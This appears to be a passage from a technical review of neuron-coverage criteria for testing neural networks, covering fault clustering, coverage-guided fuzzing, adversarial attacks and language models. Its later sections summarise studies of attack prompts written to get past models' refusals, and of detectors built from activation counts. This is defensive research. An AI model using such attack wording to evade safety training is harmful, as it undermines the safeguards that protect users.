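Clustering reduced LeNet-5's 9,270 misclassified digits to 85 estimated faults, and the 2,880 failures of a 12-layer CIFAR-10 network to 187. A test set finds a fault if it contains at least one failing image from that fault's cluster.

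To check that the clusters are related to causes, the researchers retrained two networks on their usual training data plus 85% of the images from one cluster, repeating this for each network's ten largest clusters. All the images in the clusters had been failures before retraining. On average, the retrained networks correctly classified 67% and 69% of the remaining images in the cluster, compared with 28% and 30% of the images in other clusters. Since retraining also fixed more than a quarter of the failures in other clusters, the evidence for a shared cause is the substantial difference of about 39 percentage points.

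Aghababaeyan and colleagues then compared the coverage criteria with geometric diversity, which measures how different the test images are from one another. It uses the same kind of VGG-16 features, scaled from 0 to 1:

G(S) = det(V × Vᵀ)

Each row of the matrix V lists the features of one image in the set S. The determinant G is the square of the volume that the rows span. Suppose there are two features, nose and red. An ordinary face (1, 0) and a red car (0, 1) span a square with an area of 1, so G is 1. Replacing the car with a slightly red-nosed face (1, 0.1) shrinks the area to 0.1 and G to 0.01. G is 0 if the two images are identical. It is also 0 for any set with more images than features, which limits how large a test set this method can score.

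The researchers drew 60 random test sets of each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, for six combinations of network and dataset. This gave 30 settings per measure. They counted how often each measure had a statistically significant positive rank correlation with the number of faults found:

| Measure | Significant settings out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| Standard deviation of the image features | 10 |
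| KMNC | 5 |
| TKNC | 4 |
| Surprise coverage (LSA) | 3 |
| NC | 2 |
| NBC | 2 |
| SNAC | 2 |
| Surprise coverage (DSA) | 0 |

In preliminary experiments by Aghababaeyan and colleagues, neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with the share of misclassified images. Geometric diversity became a good predictor only when they counted clusters of misclassified images instead.

The table makes the gap look wider than it is, though. With 60 test sets, a correlation becomes significant at roughly 0.25. Geometric diversity's correlations were between 0.25 and 0.39 on four of the six network and dataset combinations, so it explains only about 6 to 15% of the variation in the rankings there. On LeNet-4, a correlation of 0.26 for geometric diversity counted as significant, but one of 0.25 for neuron coverage did not.

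Geometric diversity's main advantage was its consistency. By contrast, NBC on LeNet-1 had a correlation of −0.30 for sets of 100 images and 0.32 for sets of 200, so a tester couldn't tell whether a higher score meant more faults or fewer. The coverage criteria may still have some relation to faults. They had significant positive correlations in 18 of 210 settings, where chance alone would produce about five, though this comparison is rough because the settings overlap.

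The clusters may also be an unfair target, because VGG-16 features define both the faults and geometric diversity. A set of images that is widely spread in this feature space might land in more clusters for that reason alone. Aghababaeyan and colleagues examined a related problem by clustering all the test images, including those the network classified correctly. Test sets that covered more of these general clusters did not find more faults, which is reassuring. A stronger check would be to cluster the failures using features from a different network and see whether geometric diversity still predicts how many faults a test set finds.

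The clustering also discards unusual failures. Between 3% and 9% of the failing test images didn't fit any cluster, and the researchers left them out. The clown with the red nose would probably be left out too, because such pictures are rare. The study therefore measures how well each criterion tracks common faults, although one of the main arguments for coverage is that it should lead testers to rare ones. Aghababaeyan and colleagues acknowledge that their method underestimates the number of faults, but they consider the common ones more important to find.

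The digit networks were also unusually inaccurate. The LeNet-5 among them classified 87.9% of digits correctly, compared with 98.7% for the version that Chen and colleagues tested. A better-trained network would have fewer failures to cluster, and those might be of a different kind.

### Planted defects

Researchers who plant defects in a network don't have to decide which failures count as the same fault. Planted defects can also show that a test is useful even if it causes no failures in the original network. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with network mutants, images of this kind detected about as many planted defects as ordinary test images did.

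Usman and colleagues concluded from their comparison that many structural criteria are insensitive to how well a test suite detects defects. Mutants are also harder to interpret in networks than in ordinary programs. Changing one operator in a program leaves the rest of the code as it was, but planting a defect in the training data means training the network again, and two training runs on identical data can produce different networks. Some test results will therefore change even if the planted defect has no effect, so researchers need several training runs to tell whether the defect caused the changes.

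### What a defender of coverage could reply

The broader data suggest that coverage is a poor measure of how varied the tests are, so the value of variety is a weak reason to use coverage if it doesn't predict failures. Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared geometric diversity with seven coverage criteria in 175 settings and found a significant positive correlation in only 13. Usman and colleagues likewise found many structural criteria insensitive to functional diversity. Pei and colleagues found some evidence of a link in their digit network, where images of different digits activated more neurons between them than images of the same digit. If variety is the goal, measuring it directly seems better. Doing so doesn't require access to the tested network, and geometric diversity was three to five times faster to compute than surprise coverage.

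Internal activations may still be useful for choosing tests, since the measure that worked best used them. It took activations from VGG-16, a general-purpose network, and calculated distances between images. The measures that did poorly mostly counted which parts of the tested network were active. The study can't separate the effect of the network from the effect of the formula.

Some criteria do respond to unusual inputs. SNAC rose with FGSM examples on several networks, and surprise coverage with LSA had correlations of 0.95 and 0.97 with the share of wrong answers when the driving inputs had changed lighting or blocked patches. This could help a tester notice a dirty camera. But most ordinary errors didn't show up this way, and surprise coverage worked well only with a suitable upper bound.

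The strongest defense of coverage is that it can reveal gaps in testing even if it predicts faults poorly. Inozemtseva and Holmes themselves consider code coverage useful for finding under-tested parts of a program, although they advise against using it as a quality target. A correlation between total scores doesn't test this use. A direct test would be to give two groups of testers the same amount of time, give only one group a list of uncovered neurons, and count the faults each group finds.

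Even if the list helped, it could only show which of the network's learned features the tests miss. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) warns that high neuron coverage may simply mean that the test data share the training data's biases. If neither dataset contains snow, the network may have no neuron that responds specifically to snow, and the tests can reach full coverage without snow images. Code coverage likewise doesn't reveal when necessary code is missing.

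It is also harder to write a test for an uncovered neuron than for an uncovered line of code. A programmer can read the line and work out which input would reach it. With a neuron, a tester has to find out what it responds to or have a computer search for an input that activates it.

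## Raising coverage on purpose to generate tests

A program can generate new tests by altering an existing input until more neurons activate. When testers measure the coverage of a finished suite, they have already chosen the inputs for other reasons. A program that uses coverage as its target instead selects changes that raise the score, including changes that have nothing to do with faults. Guo and colleagues describe the assumption behind such searches, which is that exploring more of a network's behaviour makes errors more likely to come to light. Even if that holds for suites that people collect, it could fail for suites that a program builds to score well.

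### The fuzzing loop

Many of these tools use coverage-guided fuzzing. DeepTest (Tian, Pei and colleagues, 2018) was an early example for self-driving networks. According to Harel-Canada and colleagues, it altered road images and used neuron coverage to guide the search. It needed only one network because it could compare the steering angle before and after each change. Slightly blurring a picture doesn't move the road, so the angle should stay about the same. This rule is an example of what software engineers call a metamorphic relation, which links a known change in the input to an expected change in the output.

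Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *DeepHunter*, built a more general tool for image classifiers. It works on batches, because networks can process many images at once:

1. Choose a batch from a pool, which at first contains only images that the network classifies correctly. DeepHunter prefers batches that it has used less often.
2. Alter some of the images by changing their brightness, contrast, blur or noise, or by shifting, scaling, shearing or rotating them.
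3. Check that each altered image is close enough to the original to deserve the same label, and discard it if not.
4. If the network gives an altered image a different label, save it as a failure and take it out of the loop.
5. Measure the coverage of the remaining altered images. If they reach anything new, add them to the pool. If not, discard them.
6. Repeat until the time runs out.

The basic loop is still in use. *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a version that keeps an input if it activates a previously uncovered neuron or causes a failure.

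The network that sorts cars from faces shows how step 5 can help. Suppose the pool contains the ordinary face (nose 1, red 0) and the red car (nose 0, red 1). The network calls a picture a car when twice the red activation exceeds the nose activation. One alteration can redden the face enough to raise the red neuron by 0.3, which isn't enough to change the label. Under KMNC with four sections per neuron, 0.3 falls into an empty section, so the fuzzer keeps the picture. A second alteration raises the neuron to 0.6, and the network calls the face a car. Under neuron coverage, the first two pictures have already covered both neurons, so the fuzzer discards the slightly red face, goes back to the original, and never raises the red neuron above 0.3.

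When Xie and colleagues used neuron coverage to guide DeepHunter on ResNet-20, it stopped finding new coverage after 24 batches and produced practically no failures. With each of the other five criteria, it produced between 6,100 and 7,900 failures on the same network. Across all seven networks, fuzzing raised KMNC from 29% to 76% on average, but neuron coverage only from 28% to 34%.

Neuron coverage also led to the fewest failures overall, 19,500 compared with 34,600 for KMNC and about 50,000 for each of the others. But on the three small digit networks it led to 14,500 failures and KMNC to only 2,400, so the best criterion depends on the network. Many of these failures may share a cause. The totals also don't show how many failures the same alterations would have produced without coverage guidance.

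### Which altered images are valid

Step 3 matters because an altered image can only keep its label if it still shows the same thing. DeepHunter allows only one shift, rotation or similar change per image. It then limits changes to pixel values, which run from 0 to 255. An image passes if it meets either condition:

- fewer than α × (number of pixels) have changed, by any amount
- no pixel has changed by β × 255 or more

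With α = 0.02 and β = 0.2, for example, a 28×28 digit can have up to 15 pixels changed by any amount, or all 784 changed by less than 51 each.

This rule measures how much an image has changed, which is only loosely related to whether its meaning has changed. Changing fifteen pixels can close the top of a 4 and turn it into a 9, although DeepHunter's own alterations would rarely do that. The rule rejects a picture brightened by 60 throughout, even though the digit is still readable.

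*FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) avoids such limits because they can exclude realistic changes in weather and lighting. It uses standard transformations such as fog, rain and motion blur. In one example, a network reads a house number 6 as a 5 after a contrast adjustment, though a person can still see the 6. Without limits, however, heavy enough fog could hide the number completely.

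Invalid images do get through in practice. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that DeepXplore and DeepTest had turned many driving scenes completely white while keeping the original steering angle as the correct answer. Nobody could steer from a white image, so a failure on one is a false alarm. Adding such images to the training data does more harm, because the network then learns to connect a blank image with a particular steering angle.

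### Adding coverage to an attack

Harel-Canada and colleagues also tested whether raising neuron coverage produces better tests. They began with two standard attacks, Carlini–Wagner and PGD. PGD repeatedly changes an image in the direction that makes the network more wrong, while keeping every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. To each attack they added a term that spreads activation across the neurons in a layer. For Carlini–Wagner, the attack then looks for the change δ to image x that minimises

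α · L(h(x + δ), y) + ‖δ‖ + λ · Σ div(out_l(x + δ), U)

The first part is low when the network h gives a label other than the correct label y. The second is the size of the change. The third measures how far the activations in each targeted layer l are from a uniform distribution U, in which all neurons are equally active. A larger λ pushes the neurons in a layer towards their average activation, which activates some inactive ones.

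The researchers used eight networks for digits, small photographs and driving, and varied λ from 0 to 100,000. They generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images each, over 200,000 images in total. For each suite, they measured neuron coverage at four thresholds and compared it with three qualities:

- Defect detection is the share of altered images that the network gets wrong.
- Naturalness has two measures, both based on a separate photo classifier. The Inception Score is higher if the classifier recognises the images confidently and they show many different things. The Fréchet Inception Distance is lower if the altered images have similar features to the originals. The researchers left out the digit networks here.
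- Evenness is 1 if the network predicts every class equally often and 0 if it always predicts the same one.

Each quality has 64 results, one for each combination of network, attack and threshold. For naturalness, the combinations also include the measure used. In this table, a positive correlation means that the quality improves as coverage rises, and a strong correlation has an absolute value of at least 0.7.

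| Quality | Strong positive | Negative, any strength | Strong negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 2 | 33 | 1 |
| Naturalness | 1 | 44 | 10 |
| Evenness of predictions | 3 | 21 | 2 |

Harel-Canada and colleagues emphasise the first two columns, but this exaggerates the harm because it compares strong positive correlations with negative correlations of any strength. Neuron coverage had no consistent relation to defect detection. Most correlations were weak, and the sign could depend on the threshold. Both strong positive correlations came from Carlini–Wagner attacks on one digit network, at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. At a threshold of 0, the correlation for the same network and attack was −0.67.

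The evidence on naturalness is more damaging. In ten of the eleven strong correlations, higher coverage went with less natural inputs. In one pair of suites, the suite with 33% neuron coverage was visibly noisier than the one with 29%, and its Fréchet distance was 2.96 compared with 0.10.

Positive correlations between coverage and evenness outnumbered negative ones by almost two to one, so the table doesn't support the paper's conclusion that higher coverage makes predictions less even. A separate experiment gives better evidence for it. The researchers altered 30 correctly classified images of each digit to raise neuron coverage by about 40%, and the share of images the network labelled as 8 rose from 10% to 45%. Images of 8s tend to activate more neurons than images of other digits, so making any digit look more like an 8 to the network is an easy way to raise coverage.

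### Why the added term weakens attacks

As λ rose from 0 to 100,000, the average attack success rate fell from 65% to 35%, most likely because the attack was optimizing for two goals and spreading activation did little to help change the label. Any unrelated second goal might have had a similar effect, so the decline doesn't show that active neurons protect a network. The two goals don't always conflict, since about 23% of the suites had a 100% success rate.

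Piat, Fadili and Jurie (2023), in *Exploring the Connection between Neuron Coverage and Adversarial Robustness in DNN Classifiers*, found the same problem with a different coverage term. Theirs spreads each neuron's activations across that neuron's own range over a batch of images, which is closer to KMNC. These are the results for an ordinary network that reads house numbers:

| Change to the images | Accuracy |
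|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| Random noise | 95% |
| Search for coverage alone | 92% |
| PGD attack | 24% |
| PGD attack with coverage term | 90% |

Piat and colleagues found that searching for coverage was barely more effective than random noise, and that adding coverage to PGD removed most of the attack's effect. They gave coverage a weight of 100, so a smaller weight would probably have weakened the attack less. When they raised coverage during training, accuracy under the PGD attack increased from 24% to 47%, but ordinary training on PGD examples increased it to 88%.

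Harel-Canada and colleagues give a more basic reason why activating every neuron is a poor goal. A single picture that activates every neuron gives full coverage without testing what the network does when some neurons are inactive. Individual neurons can also respond to several unrelated things, such as cats, foxes and cars, so activating one doesn't mean that the tests have exercised a particular feature.

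The researchers don't call neuron coverage useless, but they warn against making it the only objective. They recommend searching for failures, natural inputs and evenly spread predictions together. Their results also depend on how they tried to raise coverage, which was by spreading activation across neurons. This isn't quite the same as pushing neurons above a threshold, and on the driving network DAVE-2 it lowered neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 by 16% on average.

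### Retraining on the generated tests

Vekariya and colleagues report much more encouraging results from retraining networks on failures found by fuzzing. They compared seven criteria: neuron coverage, KMNC, NBC, three based on surprise, and latent space class dispersion (LSCD), which measures how far activations lie from the average for their class. They combined each criterion with three ways of choosing seeds and four image collections, for 84 configurations. They retrained networks on the failures found with one criterion and tested them on failures found with the others.

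Average accuracy on these held-out images rose from 2.8% to 80.4%. Average accuracy on the original test images fell by only 0.37 percentage points.

Both figures probably overstate how much retraining would help on new images. The held-out set contained only images the original network got wrong, so accuracy on it was bound to start near zero. Those images also came from the same seeds and types of transformation as the retraining images, so a network retrained on a foggy version of a street sign could be tested on another foggy version of the same sign.

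The seeds were original test images that the network had classified correctly. Retraining on altered copies of them would help the network keep getting them right, so the loss on new photographs could be larger than 0.37 points.

The criteria differed little in how much retraining helped, but greatly in how long fuzzing took. Fuzzing with KMNC took an average of two days and four and a half hours, because the tool had to track 1,500 sections for every neuron. With LSCD it took 128 minutes, 24.6 times faster than with KMNC and 8.7 times faster than with neuron coverage. Vekariya and colleagues reasonably advise users of coverage-guided fuzzing to choose one of the faster criteria.

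However, all 84 configurations used coverage guidance. If all seven criteria helped equally, the results would look the same as if none of them helped and the fog, rain and blur accounted for the whole effect. A control could keep the same seeds, transformations and number of iterations but replace the coverage check with a coin flip.

The coverage scores also give some reason to doubt that the guidance had much effect. Fuzzing guided by neuron coverage produced the lowest or second-lowest neuron coverage on all four image collections, while fuzzing guided by LSCD produced the highest KMNC on all four. The number of images each run produced may explain some of this, but if the guidance worked, fuzzing guided by a criterion should at least raise that criterion's score more than fuzzing guided by most other criteria does.

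For the surprise criteria and LSCD, the fuzzer kept an altered image if its activations were more unusual than those of the image it came from, even if earlier tests had already reached the same level. The search didn't keep track of what the suite had missed, so it wasn't guided by coverage in the usual sense either.

The choice of seeds had a clearer effect. TensorFuzz's method, which mostly picks recently added images, found failures from only 7% of the seeds. Networks retrained on those failures lost an average of 21 points of accuracy on the original test images, and 43 points on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Vekariya and colleagues' method, which limits how often the fuzzer can alter images from the same seed, found failures from 78% of the seeds, and retraining on those failures caused almost no loss of accuracy on average. Starting from many different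 images therefore seems important, and testers can do that without looking at activations.

### Comparing guided and unguided tests

Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, did include a comparison without coverage. They altered photographs of crowds and looked for cases where a network called YOLOv3 became much worse at detecting people. In most of their experiments, an altered image counted as a failure only if it also had higher coverage than its original. In the others, worse detection was enough. They then retrained the network on the failures and measured the relative improvement in its detection score:

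| Retrained on | Tested on | With coverage rule | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural changes | Clean images | 26.3% | 25.9% |
| Natural changes | Corrupted images | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| Natural changes | Adversarial examples | 60.3% | 63.5% |
| Adversarial examples | Clean images | 26.4% | 27.2% |
| Adversarial examples | Corrupted images | 35.9% | 36.4% |
| Adversarial examples | Adversarial examples | 63.5% | 67.2% |

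The coverage rule gave no significant benefit, and in five of the six comparisons the networks retrained without it did slightly better. Only two networks were retrained without the rule for each type of change, so these differences are too small to show that it was harmful. The rule also compared each image only with its own original. A fuzzer that favors images covering neurons the whole suite has missed might do better, although DeepXplore, which was designed to do this, found fewer disagreements with its coverage term than without it.

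Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *RobOT*, compared coverage as a guide for generating tests with the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. They ran their own loss-guided fuzzer and a coverage-guided one called ADAPT for the same amount of time, between 5 and 20 minutes, and retrained networks on the resulting tests. ADAPT generated more tests, 10,457 on average compared with 7,897, but retraining on them improved accuracy on adversarial examples by only 24.8%, compared with 39.7% for the loss-guided tests.

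The loss-guided fuzzer had an advantage because the adversarial examples used for evaluation came from attacks also designed to increase the loss. Wang and colleagues also found that networks retrained on examples from such attacks did noticeably worse on tests from three coverage-guided tools than on attack examples, so those tools produce failures that standard attacks don't prepare a network for. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of coverage from that of the other ways the tools alter images.

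### When the score becomes the goal

These results fit Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. A suite of ordinary digits can have higher neuron coverage because it contains more kinds of digit. A search can get the same increase by nudging every image towards an 8, so the score becomes a worse sign of variety.

Searching for higher coverage can also lead away from realistic problems. On Pavlitskaya and colleagues' original network, neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.25 was 64.8% for clean images, 63.7% for corrupted ones and 69.3% for adversarial examples. Such a search would therefore tend to select adversarial changes over corruption a camera might encounter.

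Adding other goals can block some of these shortcuts, but they are also imperfect measures. A change within a pixel limit can turn a 4 into a 9, and a naturalness score depends on what another network has learned. People still need to inspect at least a sample of the generated images.

The harm done by a poor coverage criterion depends on how testers use the results. If coverage only decides which image to alter next, and someone checks that the resulting failures are valid and have different causes, a poor criterion mostly wastes computing time. If testers instead report the final score as evidence of thorough testing, the score can mislead them, because the search was designed to raise it whether or not the tests improved.

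## Neuron criteria applied to language models

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model calculates a separate set of activations for every token in the prompt, and another set at each step as it writes its answer one token at a time. A neuron can therefore output thousands of numbers for a single prompt, and testers must decide which of them count toward coverage.

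Testers also have to choose where in the model to measure. Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks with two layers each. The attention layer combines information from different tokens, so that the representation of a pronoun can include information about the noun it refers to. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer then processes each token separately.

### Choosing a token

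Suppose a neuron has activations of 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 on four tokens in a row, and the threshold is 0.5. Whether it counts as active depends on the rule:

- Sekhon, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage*, counted each position in the text separately. Under this rule there are four neurons here, and the text activates one of them.
- Xie, Song and colleagues (2024), in *LeCov*, looked at the steps in which the model writes its answer. Their looser rule counts a neuron as covered if it passes the threshold at any step, which this one does. Their stricter rule requires more than r steps, so with r = 1 the neuron stays uncovered.
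- Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, measured mainly at the last token of the prompt. That activation is 0.4, so the neuron is inactive.
- Ren and colleagues averaged over all the tokens in the input. The average is also 0.4, so the neuron is inactive here too.

Counting each position separately creates many values to track. For texts of up to 128 tokens, BERT, a Google model from 2018, has 128 × 768 × 13 word-level values, or about 1.3 million. Sekhon and colleagues report 0.1 million, which is the number for a single layer. The attention layers add one value for each pair of positions in each of 144 attention heads, or about 2.4 million. Doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of pairs.

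Averaging each neuron's activations across tokens keeps the number of neurons fixed, but it can hide a high activation on one token. If a neuron's activation is 10 on one token out of 100 and 0 on the rest, its average is 0.1. Measuring activations at the last token of the prompt avoids this problem. In models that write from left to right, each token can only use information from itself and the tokens before it, so the last one is the only prompt token that can reflect the whole prompt. But this measurement comes before the model has written anything, so it can miss an error halfway through a long answer.

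### Criteria that need the training data

KMNC, NBC, SNAC and the surprise measures all require activations from the training data. For a large language model, collecting them would mean running the model over trillions of tokens. Zhou and colleagues needed 5.2 terabytes to store the hidden states of just 8,000 queries. Activation ranges take much less space, only two numbers per neuron, but the model still has to process the training data to find them. Many developers also don't release their training data.

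Zhou and colleagues therefore excluded all of these criteria. They also dropped neuron path coverage, because it suits only convolutional networks (image networks built from filters), and causality-aware coverage, because it took hundreds of times longer to compute than neuron coverage. That left neuron coverage (NC), the two top-k criteria (TKNC and TKNP), TensorFuzz's cluster count, and Neural Coverage (NLC) without training data.

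Ren and colleagues avoided the problem by fine-tuning models, which means training them further on a smaller dataset for one task. This let them include KMNC, NBC and SNAC. However, they seem to have set the activation ranges from a small sample, which would make the ranges so narrow that ordinary text looks like a boundary case. SNAC was between 45% and 50% on 5,000 ordinary test inputs. As with the MNIST digits, the expected SNAC depends only on the two sample sizes, so these scores suggest that the ranges came from about 5,000 inputs. If the ranges had come from all 120,000 training examples in their news dataset, the expected score would have been 4%.

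### Paraphrases, refused requests and attack prompts

Zhou and colleagues tested four models: OPT-125M, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Pythia-12B and Gemma-2-27B-it. The numbers in the names give their size, from 125 million to 27 billion weights. They started with 1,500 ordinary queries and added 500 prompts of one of three kinds:

- paraphrases of ordinary queries, which a good criterion should mostly ignore
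- harmful requests of the kind that models with safety training refuse
- attack prompts, which put such requests into wording meant to get past the refusal

This table shows how much each criterion rose in the attention layers, averaged over the four models:

| Criterion | Paraphrases | Refused requests | Attack prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC | 3.16% | 6.2% | 15.23% |
| TKNC | 7.50% | 11.3% | 17.37% |
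| TKNP | 33.02% | 24.6% | 32.99% |
| TensorFuzz clusters | 24.09% | 23.3% | 45.88% |
| NLC | 2.77% | 1.7% | 44.03% |

These are relative increases. On Llama-2, for example, NC rose by 18.87%, from 0.51 to about 0.61.

TKNP rose by about 33% for both paraphrases and attack prompts because almost every prompt produced a new pattern, adding about 500 to the existing 1,500. The increase was smaller for refused requests, probably because some prompts were repeated. The 500 requests added exactly 370 patterns on both OPT and Llama-2, which suggests that about 130 were duplicates. If so, the results for the other criteria also understate how much 500 different requests would add.

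NLC rose the most for attack prompts on OPT, by 108.73%, but by only 5.07% on Llama-2. Zhou and colleagues preferred NC and TKNC because their results were more consistent across the models.

The experiment didn't test adding 500 more ordinary queries, so it doesn't directly show how much of the increase came from having more text. But Zhou and colleagues also tried replacing 500 of the ordinary queries. Replacing them with attack prompts raised NC in the attention layers by 10.7% on average, so attack prompts do cover more new neurons than ordinary queries. Replacing them with refused requests changed NC by only −0.1%, so harmful content made little difference unless the request was rewritten as an attack.

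### Which layers separate the prompts best

In the MLP layers, attack prompts raised NC by only 2.96%. One reason is saturation, meaning that a criterion is already near its maximum. On Pythia, ordinary queries had covered 93% of the MLP neurons, so NC could rise by at most 7.5%. But saturation doesn't explain the result on Gemma, where ordinary queries covered 52% of the MLP neurons and attack prompts raised NC by only 1.54%.

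To compare layers, Zhou and colleagues subtracted the increase for paraphrases from the increase for attack prompts, setting negative results to zero:

RCG = max((C_attack − C_paraphrase) / C_ordinary, 0)

Here each C is the coverage of a whole suite. For NC, this difference ranged from 6.00% to 19.28% in the attention layers and from 0.76% to 4.29% in the MLP layers. For TKNC, it was also larger in the attention layers on three of the models, but on Llama-2 it was 21.09% in the MLP layers and 11.65% in the attention layers.

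Layer depth affected NC more than TKNC. NC separated the prompts best in blocks 5 to 21 of Llama-2's 32, blocks 5 to 30 of Gemma's 46, and blocks 23 to 33 of Pythia's 36.

Zhou and colleagues also measured coverage at ten consecutive tokens, starting with the last token of the prompt. Generating more tokens didn't help. On the three larger models, the difference between attack prompts and paraphrases shrank as the answer went on, so the last prompt token was the best place to measure and also required the least computation. This result applies to distinguishing kinds of prompt, and the best token may be different for finding a false statement near the end of an answer.

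### Detecting attacks from neuron counts

Zhou and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise attack prompts, because these activated different numbers of neurons from ordinary queries. Its input is the number of active neurons in each block's attention layer, which gives 12 numbers for OPT. The classifier was trained on 2,500 ordinary queries and 2,500 attack prompts, and averaged 93.61% accuracy across three models and six collections of prompts. In a small preliminary experiment, they also used coverage to help generate new attack prompts.

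The detector is a useful result, but it is weak evidence for coverage as a measure of testing. It learns from labelled examples which activation counts are typical of attacks, and it doesn't score a test suite or track what earlier tests have covered.

It also worked on models with no safety training to bypass. Its accuracy was 95.23% on OPT and 91.69% on Pythia, compared with 93.92% on Llama-2, which has safety training. This suggests that it mostly recognises how attack prompts are written, whether or not they succeed. On Pythia, it wrongly flagged about 18% of the ordinary questions in TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that people often answer incorrectly. These questions were not in the training data.

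The activations may contain more information than the counts. In a smaller experiment, Zhou and colleagues grouped Llama-2's hidden states for 800 queries by similarity. In an early block, refused requests and attack prompts were in the same group. By the last block, the two had separated from each other and from ordinary queries. Paraphrases stayed with the ordinary queries throughout.

### Wrong answers compared with harmless typos

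Ren and colleagues asked whether coverage criteria for language models respond to errors, track how varied the texts are and how many classes they include, and can guide the search for new tests. They used BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, GPT-2, LLaMA and T5. The tasks were classifying news, judging sentiment, comparing pairs of questions, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, translating, and summarising.

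They measured NC at three thresholds, KMNC with three numbers of sections, NBC, SNAC, causality-aware coverage and two versions of NLC. The second version, NLC+, ignores any input that would reduce the spread. This makes 11 settings for each of three types of model (those that only encode text, only generate it, or do both), or 33 in total.

For the first question, they took 5,000 inputs that the model classified correctly and made two altered copies of each, one that the model still classified correctly and one that it got wrong. In their example, changing "How" to "Htow" does not affect the answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" does. They then added either the 5,000 harmless copies or the 5,000 adversarial ones to the originals. If coverage tracks errors, the adversarial copies should raise it much more than the harmless ones.

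These are the increases in percentage points, averaged over the three types of model:

| Criterion | Harmless changes | Adversarial changes |
|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| KMNC, 100 sections | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| NBC | 20.6 | 20.6 |
| SNAC | 20.6 | 21.2 |
| Causality-aware coverage | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The average advantage of adversarial inputs is 0.32% in the abstract and 0.28% in the results section, but the changes listed there for the 33 settings average 0.23 percentage points. Whichever figure is used, harmless typos account for about 95% of the increase.

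Some of the small differences are probably real, because repeated samples gave statistically significant differences for causality-aware coverage and SNAC on all three types of model, though never for NLC or NLC+. The difference was clearest for NC at a threshold of 0.75 on models that only generate text, where adversarial inputs added 4.1 points and harmless changes added 1.9.

Averaging over all the tokens could have hidden some of the effect of errors, since a typo may strongly affect only a few tokens. On the other hand, if the attacks altered more of the text than the harmless changes did, some of the remaining advantage would come from the extra alterations. But the main result is hard to dismiss, because the comparison includes similarly altered inputs that don't cause failures, which many earlier experiments lacked.

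### Better evidence for variety

Ren and colleagues tested whether coverage tracks variety by comparing 5,000 different texts with two sets of altered copies of a small subset, one as large as the original suite and one larger. They expected the different texts to have the highest coverage, followed by the larger set of copies and then the smaller one. Yuan and colleagues had used a similar test for NLC, and Kim and colleagues had questioned whether its expected order is always right.

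The criteria produced this order in 26 of the 33 classification settings. Random guessing would order three suites correctly one time in six, or in about five or six of the 33 settings. For translation and summarisation, the criteria produced the order in 18 of 22 settings. The total is 44 of 55, although the paper prints 44 of 56. NBC, SNAC and causality-aware coverage produced the order in every setting, while the two versions of NLC did so in only four of ten.

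The test of class variety used 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split equally between two classes. For BERT, NC at a threshold of 0.75 rose from 59.0% to 67.5% and then to 83.0%. The criteria produced the expected order in 30 of 33 settings.

That result is weaker than it sounds. If the 5,000 texts include the original 2,500, coverage can't fall under most of these criteria, so only the comparison between one class and two is a real test, and it is an easy one. A tester with labelled data can just count the classes, and the experiment doesn't show whether coverage would distinguish a slightly unbalanced suite from a balanced one. The criteria could be more useful for choosing varied texts from a large unlabelled collection.

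The results were similar for BERT, with 110 million weights, and LLaMA, with 7 billion. Both are far smaller than the leading models of 2026, and the tests are mostly short texts with a single correct label. The results provide little evidence about long conversations or models that work as agents.

### Filtering and generating tests

Sekhon and colleagues used coverage to remove redundant tests. They adapted KMNC to BERT and RoBERTa, counting only words and word pairs that mattered to the model's predictions. For each kind of test, they started with up to 1,500 automatically generated sentences and kept a sentence only if it raised coverage enough. This removed about 63% of the sentences on average.

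They report that the remaining tests failed more often, by 13.78 percentage points on BERT and 7.29 on RoBERTa. But these figures use the best of ten coverage thresholds for each kind of test. Averaged over the thresholds, the failure rate rose by 1.55 points on BERT and fell by 1.85 on RoBERTa. A tester would have to check the answers to find the best threshold, which defeats much of the purpose of filtering.

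Choosing additional training data by coverage also made little difference. BERT classified sentiment with 90.41% accuracy after retraining on 6,541 examples chosen this way, compared with 90.45% with the same number of random examples.

Ren and colleagues tested whether coverage can guide fuzzing. They began with 1,000 texts and generated 10,000 new ones by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses or repeating words. On the classification tasks, they counted how many of the new texts changed the model's answer without changing the meaning:

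| Guidance | Adversarial texts out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| NC | 1,604 |
| SNAC | 1,801 |
| NBC | 1,815 |
| All three | 2,045 |

The abstract says that guidance produced 4.56% more adversarial texts, but the introduction says 3.35%. The results support the abstract's figure, because the share of adversarial texts rose from 15.89% to 20.45%, a difference of 4.56 percentage points. No difference in the table matches 3.35. In relative terms, using all three criteria produced 29% more adversarial texts. NC alone produced only 15 more texts, which could easily be chance.

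Changes guided by all three criteria also damaged translations and summaries more than random changes did. They reduced BLEU, a score for how closely a text matches a reference version, by 10.65%, compared with 7.11% for random changes. Calculating the criteria took about four and a half minutes for classification and just over two hours for translation and summarisation.

However, the comparison may not isolate the effect of coverage. The unguided version appears to alter only the original texts, while the guided version can alter the same text repeatedly. The tool can also keep more texts when it uses all three criteria than when it uses one. The extra failures could therefore come partly from accumulated changes, even if coverage is no better than chance at choosing which texts to keep.

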